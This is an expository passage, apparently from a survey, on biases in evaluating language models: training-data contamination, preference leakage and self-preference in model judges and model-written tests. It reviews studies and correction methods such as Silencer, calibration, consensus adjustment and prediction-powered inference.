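Training data often contains reworded versions of test problems. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for them and found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When the researchers added reworded MuSR problems to training data at a realistic rate, about four in every 10,000 examples, scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points.

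Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers decide in advance on changes that shouldn't affect a test's difficulty, such as new names and numbers, and report scores with and without them. A clear difference is evidence, though not proof, that the model relies on a familiar pattern.

### What an answer key leaves out

Combining any of these question designs with an answer key removes preference leakage completely, but it limits the test to questions with answers a program can check. White and colleagues accept that LiveBench can't include a request for a travel guide to Hawaii, which is the kind of task developers adopted model judges to grade.

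LiveBench includes some open-ended writing, but it scores only part of the result. In one task, the model writes a story based on a news article while following instructions such as a minimum length or a fixed closing phrase. A program checks only whether the model followed the instructions, so a dull or incoherent story can get full marks. Wren's team can't use this score to find out whether people will enjoy its writing.

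Testers can partly make up for this with automated checks. Programming is the clearest example. It showed the most preference leakage of any subject when judges only read the code, but testers can run the code on sample inputs instead. They can also use a program to check that a spreadsheet balances or that a timetable has no clashes. These checks show whether the work functions, but not whether it is clear or pleasant to use.

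Rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no criteria, apply to more tasks. One criterion for the Hawaii guide might be that it mentions the cost of travel between islands. But a model usually has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on criteria that a program could have verified. Rubrics reduce the influence of the judge's taste but don't eliminate it, so testers who use them still need an unrelated judge.

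When a test matches free-form answers to a key, a model may have to judge whether each answer is correct. For a question about the capital of Australia, it might have to decide whether "It's Canberra, not Sydney" matches "Canberra". This requires much less judgement than grading an essay, though a judge related to the model being tested could still be lenient about a vague answer.

The table separates the choice of questions from the choice of scoring, because each affects only one of the two threats.

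| Design | Protection against data contamination | Protection against preference leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly replaced questions | Good for models whose training ended before the material appeared | None |
| Private questions | Good while they stay secret, unless the source material is public | None, and outsiders can't regrade the answers |
| Reworded questions | Usually slight | None |
| New questions based on old ones | Better, but they may test something else | None |
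| Questions generated by a program | Good against memorised answers, weaker against practice on the same pattern | None from the questions, but the computed answers can replace a judge |
| Answer key or executable check | None | Complete, for the parts of the work it can check |
| Rubric marked by a related judge | None | Partial at best |
| Replaced questions with an answer key, as in LiveBench | Good, if the replacements keep coming | Complete, but much open-ended work is left out |

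## Test questions written by models

A language model can write new test questions cheaply, which makes it easier to replace old ones before candidates memorise them. But the model that writes the questions may itself be a candidate, or a relative of one, and its questions may happen to favour that candidate.

Suppose Heron 2 writes a test and Wren takes it. The questions will probably cover subjects that Heron 2 handles well and use its usual phrasing. Wren learned from 30,000 of Heron 2's answers, so it could have an advantage even if an unrelated judge graded the test. Most experiments cover a simpler case, in which a model takes a test it wrote.

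### Three models that wrote, took and graded tests

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, first posted in September 2025, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. For each of these six directions, each model wrote 200 texts with a set topic, style and length. All three models translated every text, and each model graded the translations of its own texts from 1 to 6.

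The researchers converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 the best, and averaged them. Write r(i, o) for the average rank of model i on the test that model o wrote and graded. Then

bias(i) = r(i, i) − average of r(i, o) over the other models o

A negative bias means that a model ranks higher on its own test than on its rivals' tests. These are the average ranks for the four directions into English:

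| Test written and graded by | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

(Ties were common, which is why each row adds up to less than six.)

Each model came first on its own test. Claude's bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2, or −0.550, compared with −0.294 for GPT and −0.261 for Gemini. Someone who relied on Claude's test would have picked Claude, which came last on the other two. Those two tests could be wrong, since the measure uses their results in place of human judgments. Kurdish was an exception to the pattern, as Gemini showed no bias there (0.005).

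### Writing the test and grading it

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing the texts by replacing the models' grades with those of MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality from outside the three model families. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of texts written by people.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
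| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Writing the texts alone produced most of GPT's combined bias but only about a sixth of Claude's. Claude's bias grew from −0.093 to −0.550 when it also graded them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The last row complicates this, because grading alone produced more bias in Gemini and GPT than writing and grading together. The researchers caution that this row isn't directly comparable because the human-written texts were different. The two effects evidently don't simply add up, but an outside judge would still have left some of the bias, especially GPT's.

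### Repetitive texts

One possible cause of the bias is that a model avoids writing what it can't translate. In the main experiment, each model had to supply its own translation along with each text. When the researchers asked for the text alone, the texts were harder to translate. The average error score for Gemini's Bemba texts rose from 2.73 to 8.49. But the bias remained, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude on Bemba, so this can't be the whole cause.

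Xu and colleagues put more weight on each model's writing habits. They compared every text with the five most similar texts from each model, counting shared sequences of characters. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. All three models also used a narrower vocabulary than human writers. A model might translate its own stock phrases better than other models do, and then give the familiar result a higher score.

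By the researchers' measure of repeated four-word sequences, 22.3% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts and 5.8% of GPT's had degenerated into repetition, compared with none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word for "activities" dozens of times. Gemini translated this text into a normal English paragraph.

The researchers suggest that models cope better with their own breakdowns than their rivals do, but the evidence is slight. Gemini produced 89 broken texts, and the researchers' percentages imply that it translated 12 of them cleanly, while GPT translated eight and Claude five. Breakdowns also can't explain why Claude, which had none, showed the largest combined bias.

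### Choosing the most varied texts

If repetition causes the bias, a more varied test should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this by taking three sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts: the most alike, a random selection and the most varied. They used MetricX-QE for the grading, so these figures show only the bias from writing, averaged over Aymara and Bemba:

| Texts used | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
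|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

The bias shrank for all three models. The paper describes the effect as more modest for Claude, but in its figures Claude's bias changed the most, by 0.250, compared with 0.101 for GPT and 0.070 for Gemini.

A tester who didn't select for variety would use an ordinary set of texts, not the most repetitive one, so the random selection is the more realistic baseline. Compared with that baseline, choosing the most varied texts changed the bias by only 0.037 for Gemini, 0.045 for GPT and 0.098 for Claude. It also requires the tester to generate four times as many texts as the test needs.

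Filtering reduced bias less when each model also graded its own test. Gemini's bias shrank from −0.400 with the most similar texts to −0.250 with the most varied, and Claude's from −0.685 to −0.600. GPT's change, from −0.280 to −0.265, was not significant. A tester who filters the questions therefore still needs a separate judge.

### Where the bias was small

When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the combined bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' command of English, which let all three write varied texts with few distinctive features.

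Models' repetitive writing can't be the only reason the direction of translation mattered, because it also mattered when people had written the texts. For those texts, GPT's bias as a grader was −0.44 for translations into English and 0.05 for translations out of it. GPT may have favoured its own English prose, which would show only in the translations into English.

The researchers repeated the experiment with open-ended chatbot prompts:

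| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

They describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's bias was about the same in all three languages.

A bias can also be small because the test is too easy. In Chinese-to-English translation, each model still gave itself the highest average grade, but all three models scored at least 5.998 out of 6 on Gemini's test. Favouritism can hardly raise scores that are this close to the maximum, and such scores barely distinguish good models from better ones.

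The tests worked better for ranking weaker models. All three put Google's Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen 3 third on Bemba, although GPT's test placed Qwen lower than the others did. Xu and colleagues conclude that strong models can reliably rank much weaker ones. This helps a team choosing between open models, but the experiment didn't compare students of different question writers. If Heron 2 wrote a test for Wren and Finch, its questions could still suit Wren better, even if Heron 2 were much more capable than both.

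### Silencer and the wrong answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied tests with answer keys, where no judge has to assess style. They divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, which allows for some tests being harder than others. Bias is the difference between two of these ratios:

bias = ratio on the model's own test − ratio on a human-written test

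Here a positive number means that the model's own test favours it, the opposite of Xu and colleagues' convention. Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written test, where they also average 50%. The model's score divided by the reference average is 1.10 on its own test and 1.00 on the human-written test, so the bias is the difference, 0.10.

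Across seven models, the average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The measure depends on the human-written test being uncontaminated. Some models had negative bias on nearly all the model-written tests, which Yuan and colleagues traced to contamination that had inflated those models' scores on the human-written tests.

The researchers tested three possible causes of the bias separately. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword human-written questions. For subject matter, they kept the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them, as a stand-in for people. For errors in the answer key, they kept the human-written questions and used the model's answers as the key. In mathematics, the biases were 0.021, 0.025 and 0.092 respectively. These add up to more than the total bias of 0.103, so the causes overlap, but errors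 in the key were clearly the largest cause in both subjects.

If a model writing a test misclassifies 91 as a prime number, it will put that error in the answer key and later give the same answer, which the program will mark correct. A rival that correctly factors 91 as 7 × 13 will lose the point. An answer key therefore protects against a judge's preferences, but a key written by a model can still favour that model. It might also favour a student that had learned the same mistakes, though Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

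Their remedy, Silencer, uses several question writers and has four steps:

1. Each model lists the topics and other features that questions should cover, then improves its list using everyone else's. It writes its questions from the improved list.
2. A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question.
3. All the models answer each question. The original writer reads their answers and reasoning, then confirms or corrects its key.
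4. The tester combines the tests, taking more questions from those that seem less biased.

The last step doesn't need a human-written test. It starts by giving each test an equal share of the combined test and calculates every model's combined score. It then measures how closely the scores on each test correlate with the combined scores, gives larger shares to the tests with the highest correlations, and repeats the calculation until the shares settle.

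| Test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's test | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| After steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Corrected tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Full Silencer | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Across these results and a second way of writing questions, Silencer reduced the average bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It also made the tests more accurate, raising their correlation with scores on human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Silencer used about 30% more tokens.

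Most of the improvement came from combining the tests, largely because mixing dilutes each writer's bias. If each writer's questions favour only that writer, an equal mixture from three writers should leave a third of the bias. In mathematics, that would reduce the bias from 0.100 to 0.033, and the researchers measured 0.031. With seven writers, the bias fell to 0.008. Adjusting each writer's share of the mixture barely helped with three writers, because there were too few tests to identify which ones differed from the rest.

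Correcting the answer keys helped less than the final figures suggest. The share that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so by that measure about one in nine was still wrong. Combining the tests mainly keeps the errors from all favouring the same model.

The measure also misses any advantage that a model's questions give its relatives. The seven writers included two GPT models and three built by Alibaba or on Alibaba's Qwen models. If the Qwen-based tests all favoured Qwen-based candidates, their scores would agree with one another and step 4 could give them larger shares. Yuan and colleagues tested Silencer only on tasks with answer keys, so it's unclear how well it would work for essays.

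### Would rotating the question writers be enough?

Silencer's results suggest that rotating the models that write the questions helps when those same models are being tested. The evidence is mixed on whether questions favour the writer's whole family, partly because some families write harder questions than others.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models from eight families write and answer computer science questions. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family than on other families' questions, and four other families scored between 0.7 and 1.8 points higher. Grok models scored nearly the same on both, while Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower on their own family's questions and Claude models scored 9.1 points lower.

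The researchers warn that a family might do badly on its own questions because it writes difficult ones, and their data support this. Claude and Qwen wrote the two hardest sets, which the candidates as a group answered correctly about 86% and 85% of the time, compared with 88% to 91% for the other sets. That difficulty is enough to explain Qwen's loss. Claude's questions were only about three points harder than average, so something else seems to have lowered Claude's score.

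The same problem affects the bias analysis in *PolicyLLM* (2026), which introduces PolicyBench, a test of how well models understand public policy. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen 3 wrote the questions. GPT-4o scored 82% on its own questions and 75% on the standard mixture. The paper attributes this gap to familiarity, but GPT-4o scored 85% on Qwen's questions. Claude scored 69% on its own questions and 84% on the mixture. The paper calls this self-strictness, but Claude's questions were the hardest of the three sets for six of the seven models tested.

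Some of the PolicyBench figures also look inconsistent. Llama 4 scored 82% on the mixture but between 84% and 89% on each writer's questions alone, which shouldn't happen if the mixture represents all three sets. The results still suggest that the ranking depends on which models write the questions. Dropping Qwen's questions left it almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.90, but dropping GPT's changed it more, with a correlation of 0.61.

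Two other studies found little favouritism in questions written by models. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares each family's accuracy on its own questions with that of all other models. The difference was −0.5 points for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini and 2.0 for Claude. It also depends on the models' ability, though, so a weak family could benefit from its own questions and still show no advantage. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) tested search engines with queries written by GPT-4 and an older model, T5. Compared with real queries, these gave little or no advantage to search engines built on the model that wrote them.

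Grading may be the larger problem in search evaluation too. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that search engines based on language models score higher when a language model decides which results are relevant.

Models can also distort a test by helping to select its questions. If a tester keeps the questions that a group of models gets wrong, the test will concentrate on those models' weaknesses. This can lower the scores of their relatives too, since they may share those weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, selected questions this way using models from five families. The paper warns readers to allow for this when comparing the grammar scores of those models and their relatives.

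Rotation therefore weakens the link between writer and candidate but does not remove it. If Heron, Kestrel and Plover each write a third of a test, each family may gain a little from its own third, and so may students such as Wren, while a candidate with no tie to any of them gains nothing.

### Keeping the question writer and the candidate apart

A stricter rule would stop candidates from answering questions written by their relatives. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, proposed an early version called peer-examination. Each model writes questions for the other models and grades their answers, and the tester combines the results by voting. This stops models from taking their own tests but doesn't separate relatives. For example, the examiners included ChatGPT and Vicuna, so ChatGPT could write questions for Vicuna, which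 had learned from ChatGPT's family of models.

Excluding related writers also means that candidates answer different questions. Leaving Heron's questions out of Wren's test would unfairly raise Wren's score if those questions were harder than the rest, just as leaving out a harsh judge would. If a writer unrelated to all the candidates is available, the tester could correct for this by having it write some questions that every candidate answers, but it's simpler to have it write the whole test.

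CoEval, the open-source ranking tool, has an option to leave related judges out of the grading but no equivalent rule for question writers. The question writers, candidates and judges all come from the same pool of models, and nothing in the design that Apartsin and Aperstein describe stops a candidate from answering questions written by itself or by another model from its vendor.

The question writer can also influence the grading, because it writes the marking guide. If Heron 2 wrote a guide that rewarded answers for ending with a caution, even a judge from an unrelated family would have to give Wren credit for doing so.

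CoEval is meant to work without human labels or raters, so it doesn't require anyone to check the questions. One of the examples that Apartsin and Aperstein present as realistic asks about a pregnant woman who is taking oral contraceptives. The tool had combined "pregnancy" with a drug interaction, and the model writing the question described an unlikely patient. More varied questions wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake, but a person reading a sample of the questions would probably catch it.

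A CoEval user could close part of the gap by choosing a question writer from a family with no candidates in the test. For Wren, that means avoiding both Heron and models from Wren's own developer, so the user again needs to know which model wrote Wren's training data.

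## Correcting the answers or the scores

Sometimes a tester can't change the judge, the training data or the questions. A leaderboard's operators, for example, may have chosen their judge years ago, and the models they test are already trained. The tester can still rewrite the answers before the judge reads them, or adjust the verdicts afterwards. The most dependable adjustments use human grades, which cost money, so much of the research is about how few grades are enough.

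### Removing the style

Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers without changing their meaning. One rewrite removed style, such as tone and sentence rhythm, another removed formatting, and a third replaced distinctive wording. The table gives the preference leakage score for each pair of judges:

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
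| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording replaced | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style cut the score by nearly half for GPT and Gemini, but by only about a fifth for LLaMA and Gemini. The researchers conclude that wording matters little, which fits the results for LLaMA and Gemini but not for GPT and Gemini, where replacing the wording cut the score by more than a third. They didn't remove all three features at once, so it's unclear how much leakage would survive a complete rewrite.

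In a second test, Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already judged, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured error bias, which shows whether a judge's mistakes favour one model, the target:

error bias = ( wrong verdicts for the target / comparisons it should have lost ) − ( wrong verdicts against the target / comparisons it should have won )

Suppose people preferred a rival to Wren in 200 comparisons, and the judge wrongly chose Wren in 60 of them, or 30%. People preferred Wren in another 150, and the judge wrongly chose the rival in 18, or 12%. The error bias is the difference between the two rates, 18 percentage points. An error bias of zero means only that the rates are equal, so a judge that picks at random also gets zero.

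| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Asking the judge to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

The rise from 17.8 to 18.7 is too small to show that paraphrasing does harm, especially since Li and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they used. But paraphrasing didn't help as much as expected from the first test.

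Differences in the answers may explain part of this. In the first test, the students differed mainly in which model's text they had learned from, so style accounted for much of the difference between their answers. The second test used older public models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, whose answers also differ in accuracy and detail, and paraphrasing does not remove those differences. The judges also differed, since Gemini, which showed most of the favouritism in the main experiment, did not judge the second test.

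The two measures also improve for different reasons. If Qwen's rewriting blurred real differences between the answers, both judges would have moved towards 50%, and the preference leakage score would have fallen without either judge becoming more accurate. Error bias compares the judge with people, so agreement between judges alone doesn't improve it.

The second test may not have measured preference leakage. According to the paper's main text, one answer in each pair comes from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. According to the appendix, the other answer comes from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the test measured whether GPT-4 preferred its own answers to those of its student model, which is self-preference.

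### Small disguises and thorough ones

Mahbub and Feng (2026) examined the effects of disguise more closely in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against a rival's. They concentrated on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, so choosing its own was always a mistake.

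Their first disguise was tiny. A separate model replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and more likely to pick the right one:

| Judge | Right verdicts, original answers | Right verdicts, two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
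| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Thirty hired annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality, so the synonyms hadn't simply made the answers worse. But most of the bias remained, and three of these four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral improved the most although it had originally recognised only 8% of its own answers, so recognition can't be the only explanation.

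The disguise can also make a judge less accurate when its own answer is the right one. Across all cases with exactly one right answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest.

Replacing two words with synonyms helps, but paraphrasing the whole answer made self-preference worse. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers seemed to be in the judge's own style. The judge then recognised its own answers more often and favoured them more. The researchers' explanation is that once the style is the same, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is naturally its own. The paraphrases may also have weakened the rivals' arguments, since the human check covered only the synonyms.

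Rewriting Wren's answers to disguise their style would have the same limit. It can remove Heron's bullet points, but if Wren also learned some of Heron 2's mistakes, Heron 2 Pro may share them and mark them correct. Rewriting also changes what the test measures. A clear layout helps readers, but a tester who strips it from every answer no longer gives any model credit for it.

### Judging one quality at a time

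A tester can also leave the answers unchanged and split the verdict into smaller decisions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins the comparison. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression more easily than five specific decisions.

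The researchers measured self-preference using pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, scored 74.1% on the first measure and 43.4% on the second, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points.

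Structured scoring reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four strongly biased judges the researchers tried it on. Much of that average comes from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The other three must have averaged a reduction of about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead sometimes made the bias slightly worse, although it had slightly lowered GPT-4's error bias in the test by Li and colleagues.

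Yang and colleagues didn't test their method against preference leakage, and there's some reason to doubt it would work. Li and colleagues found similar preference leakage scores whichever criterion their judges cited. If the judge favours Wren on all five qualities, the majority verdict will too.

### Subtracting the bias

Contextual calibration, the most successful method in the second test by Li and colleagues, estimates how biased the judge is on each kind of question and subtracts that amount. They describe it only briefly. A simple version would work like this:

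1. The tester sets aside some comparisons for calibration and keeps them out of the final score.
2. People grade these held-out comparisons, and so does the judge.
3. For each kind of question, the tester calculates how far the judge's preference for the target exceeds the human one.
4. When the judge grades a new comparison, the tester subtracts the figure for the most similar held-out questions.

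Suppose the judge gives Wren 64% on the held-out writing questions and people give it 55%, while in mathematics the figures are 53% and 52%. The judge's bias is nine points for writing and one for mathematics. If the judge gives Wren's answer a 58% chance of being better than a rival's, subtracting the bias leaves 49% for a writing question, so the rival wins, and 57% for a mathematics question, so Wren still wins.

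Auto-calibration subtracts the same constant from every score. With equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the constant would be five points, which is too little for writing and too much for mathematics. This mismatch doesn't explain why auto-calibration raised the error bias from 17.8 to 20.7. Li and colleagues estimate the constant from the probabilities the judge gives to each model. Without human grades to show how often a weak model deserves to win, this method can count deserved losses as bias and add points to the model's score. That could explain the rise if the targets were weak models like Alpaca.

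Contextual calibration cut the error bias to 7.3, about two-fifths of its original size. The method also needs held-out data with the same judge as the test, similar questions and similar pairs of models. Dividing that data by kind of question makes each estimate less certain. With 100 graded comparisons for one kind of question, and a judge that disagrees with people on a quarter of them, the estimated bias could be off by about ten points either way.

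A newer method can correct bias in many groups of comparisons at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats bias as a gap between how confident the judge is and how often people agree with it, within a group such as "one answer comes from the judge's family". The method measures this gap separately at each level of confidence, because a judge that is overconfident in some verdicts and underconfident in others can seem fair on average. On five human preference datasets, the correction reduced these gaps and improved the judges' accuracy.

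Wren would fall outside the family group because a different company made it. A tester who knew about Heron 2 could add a group for Heron's students. Otherwise, the correction depends on whether a numerical summary of the text captures the pattern in the judge's mistakes. The summary might capture it, since BERT could usually distinguish the students of different generators.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

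Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to do without human grades by using the average opinion of several judges as the standard. Their method adjusts Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each candidate has a rating, and after every comparison it changes:

new rating = old rating + K × ( result − expected result )

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the two candidates' current ratings. K is normally fixed and sets how much one comparison counts. If K is 32 and a candidate with a 60% chance of winning wins, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.6), or 12.8 points.

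In UDA, a small neural network sets K, which controls how far Elo ratings move after each comparison, and replaces the usual 1 for a win or 0 for a loss with a fraction. The network compares both answers with the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can learn to give less weight to a verdict that seems to favour an answer for resembling the judge's. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

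Zhang and colleagues trained the network on verdicts from ten models, which judged one another's answers to 500 Arena-Hard questions. They then tested it on 100 new questions with human preferences. The spread between the judges' ratings shrank by 63.4%, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Averaging the ten judges' ratings gave a higher correlation, 0.89. UDA is therefore most useful to a tester who can run only one judge after the training, because one who already has all ten sets of verdicts would do better to average them.

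Agreement between judges is not enough. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, below its starting value.

A little algebra shows why a consensus can't remove a bias that every judge shares. Write a judge's rating of a candidate as

rating = q + s + e

where q is the candidate's quality, s is the bias that all the judges share, and e is the judge's own deviation. The deviations average to zero, so the consensus is q + s. Moving each judge a fraction w of the way towards it gives

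new rating = q + s + (1 − w) × e

The judge's own deviation shrinks, but s stays the same. If three judges overrate Wren by 10, 6 and 2 points, making them agree completely leaves all three overrating it by 6, so the fairest judge becomes three times as biased. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of UDA, that the judges' total bias never increases. In this example it stays at 18 points.

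The UDA paper acknowledges that its method could reinforce a bias held by most of the judges. This is a real risk, because judges on a panel often make the same mistakes. Three of the ten judges were GLM models from Zhipu AI, where the lead author was an intern, so any preference those three share has extra weight in the consensus.

### Anchoring the judge to human grades

With a random sample of human grades, a tester can correct a judge's average without knowing what caused the bias. The technique is called prediction-powered inference. The tester takes the judge's average on the ungraded comparisons, then adds the average difference between people and the judge on the graded ones:

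corrected average = judge's average on the ungraded comparisons + average of ( human verdict − judge's verdict ) on the graded ones

In the original example, Heron 2 Pro gave Wren 290 wins out of 500. Suppose the team picks 100 of those comparisons at random and pays people to grade them. The judge gave Wren 60 wins in that sample, but people give it 54, which is 6 percentage points lower. On the other 400, the judge gave Wren 230 wins, or 57.5%. Subtracting the 6 points gives a corrected win rate of 51.5%.

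This is close to the 52% that a fair judge would have given, and the team didn't need to know that Heron 2 had written the training data. But the estimate is not very precise. Suppose the judge and the people disagreed on 20 of the 100 comparisons:

| Method | Wren's win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 58.0% | ±4.3 points, ignoring bias |
| People alone, on 100 comparisons | 54.0% | ±9.8 points |
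| Corrected average | 51.5% | ±9.9 points |
| Best mixture of the last two | 52.8% | ±8.3 points |

The simple correction is no more precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the 100 human grades. A weighted mixture of the corrected average and the human average is more precise. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and here it is 49% for the corrected average. The mixture is as precise as 140 human grades alone, so the judge's 500 verdicts have saved the team about 40 human grades.

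The team must grade a random sample, because a sample of easy questions would hide the bias. It also needs new grades for each candidate. If Finch has no tie to Heron, the team cannot use grades of Finch's answers to estimate how much the judge favours Wren.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the technique to search results, where people grade individual documents but the score applies to the whole list. It also reports a trial on a live product.

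### How many grades can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can achieve. When every verdict is simply right or wrong, no unbiased method that treats the scores as a black box and samples at random can beat the best mixture. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human grade is worth at most

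1 / ( 1 − ρ² )

grades, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the Wren example ρ is about 0.60, so 100 grades could never be worth more than about 156.

They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the candidate's answers are. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of human grades needed by at most half.

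Suppose a candidate answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly but passes five wrong ones and fails five right ones. Only half of the ten answers it fails are really wrong, so its verdicts are little help in finding the candidate's mistakes. By the formula, 100 human grades are worth about 125, even though the judge is right 90% of the time.

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still have a large bias. If it agrees with them on 90% of the answers and all its mistakes favour the candidate, the candidate's score is ten points too high, which is often much more than the gap between leading models.

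In experiments with real models, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, each human grade was worth less than two grades used without a judge, for all six candidates. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded the limit only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of these verdicts helped somewhat, and raised the value of a human grade to slightly above two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B.

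The proven limit doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a tester has enough data to train a specialised judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests another way to reduce the grading people must do: choosing carefully which kinds of answers they grade. Dorner and colleagues tried a related approach, dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each, but it rarely did better than a factor of two for leading models.

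For a small test, it may be simplest to have people grade everything. Grading all 500 of Wren's comparisons would cost about $150 at the price AlpacaEval's documentation gives for crowd workers. The correction is more useful for large tests and for questions that only experts can grade. But the models being tested in those cases are often the best ones, so the judge is least likely to be more capable than they are.
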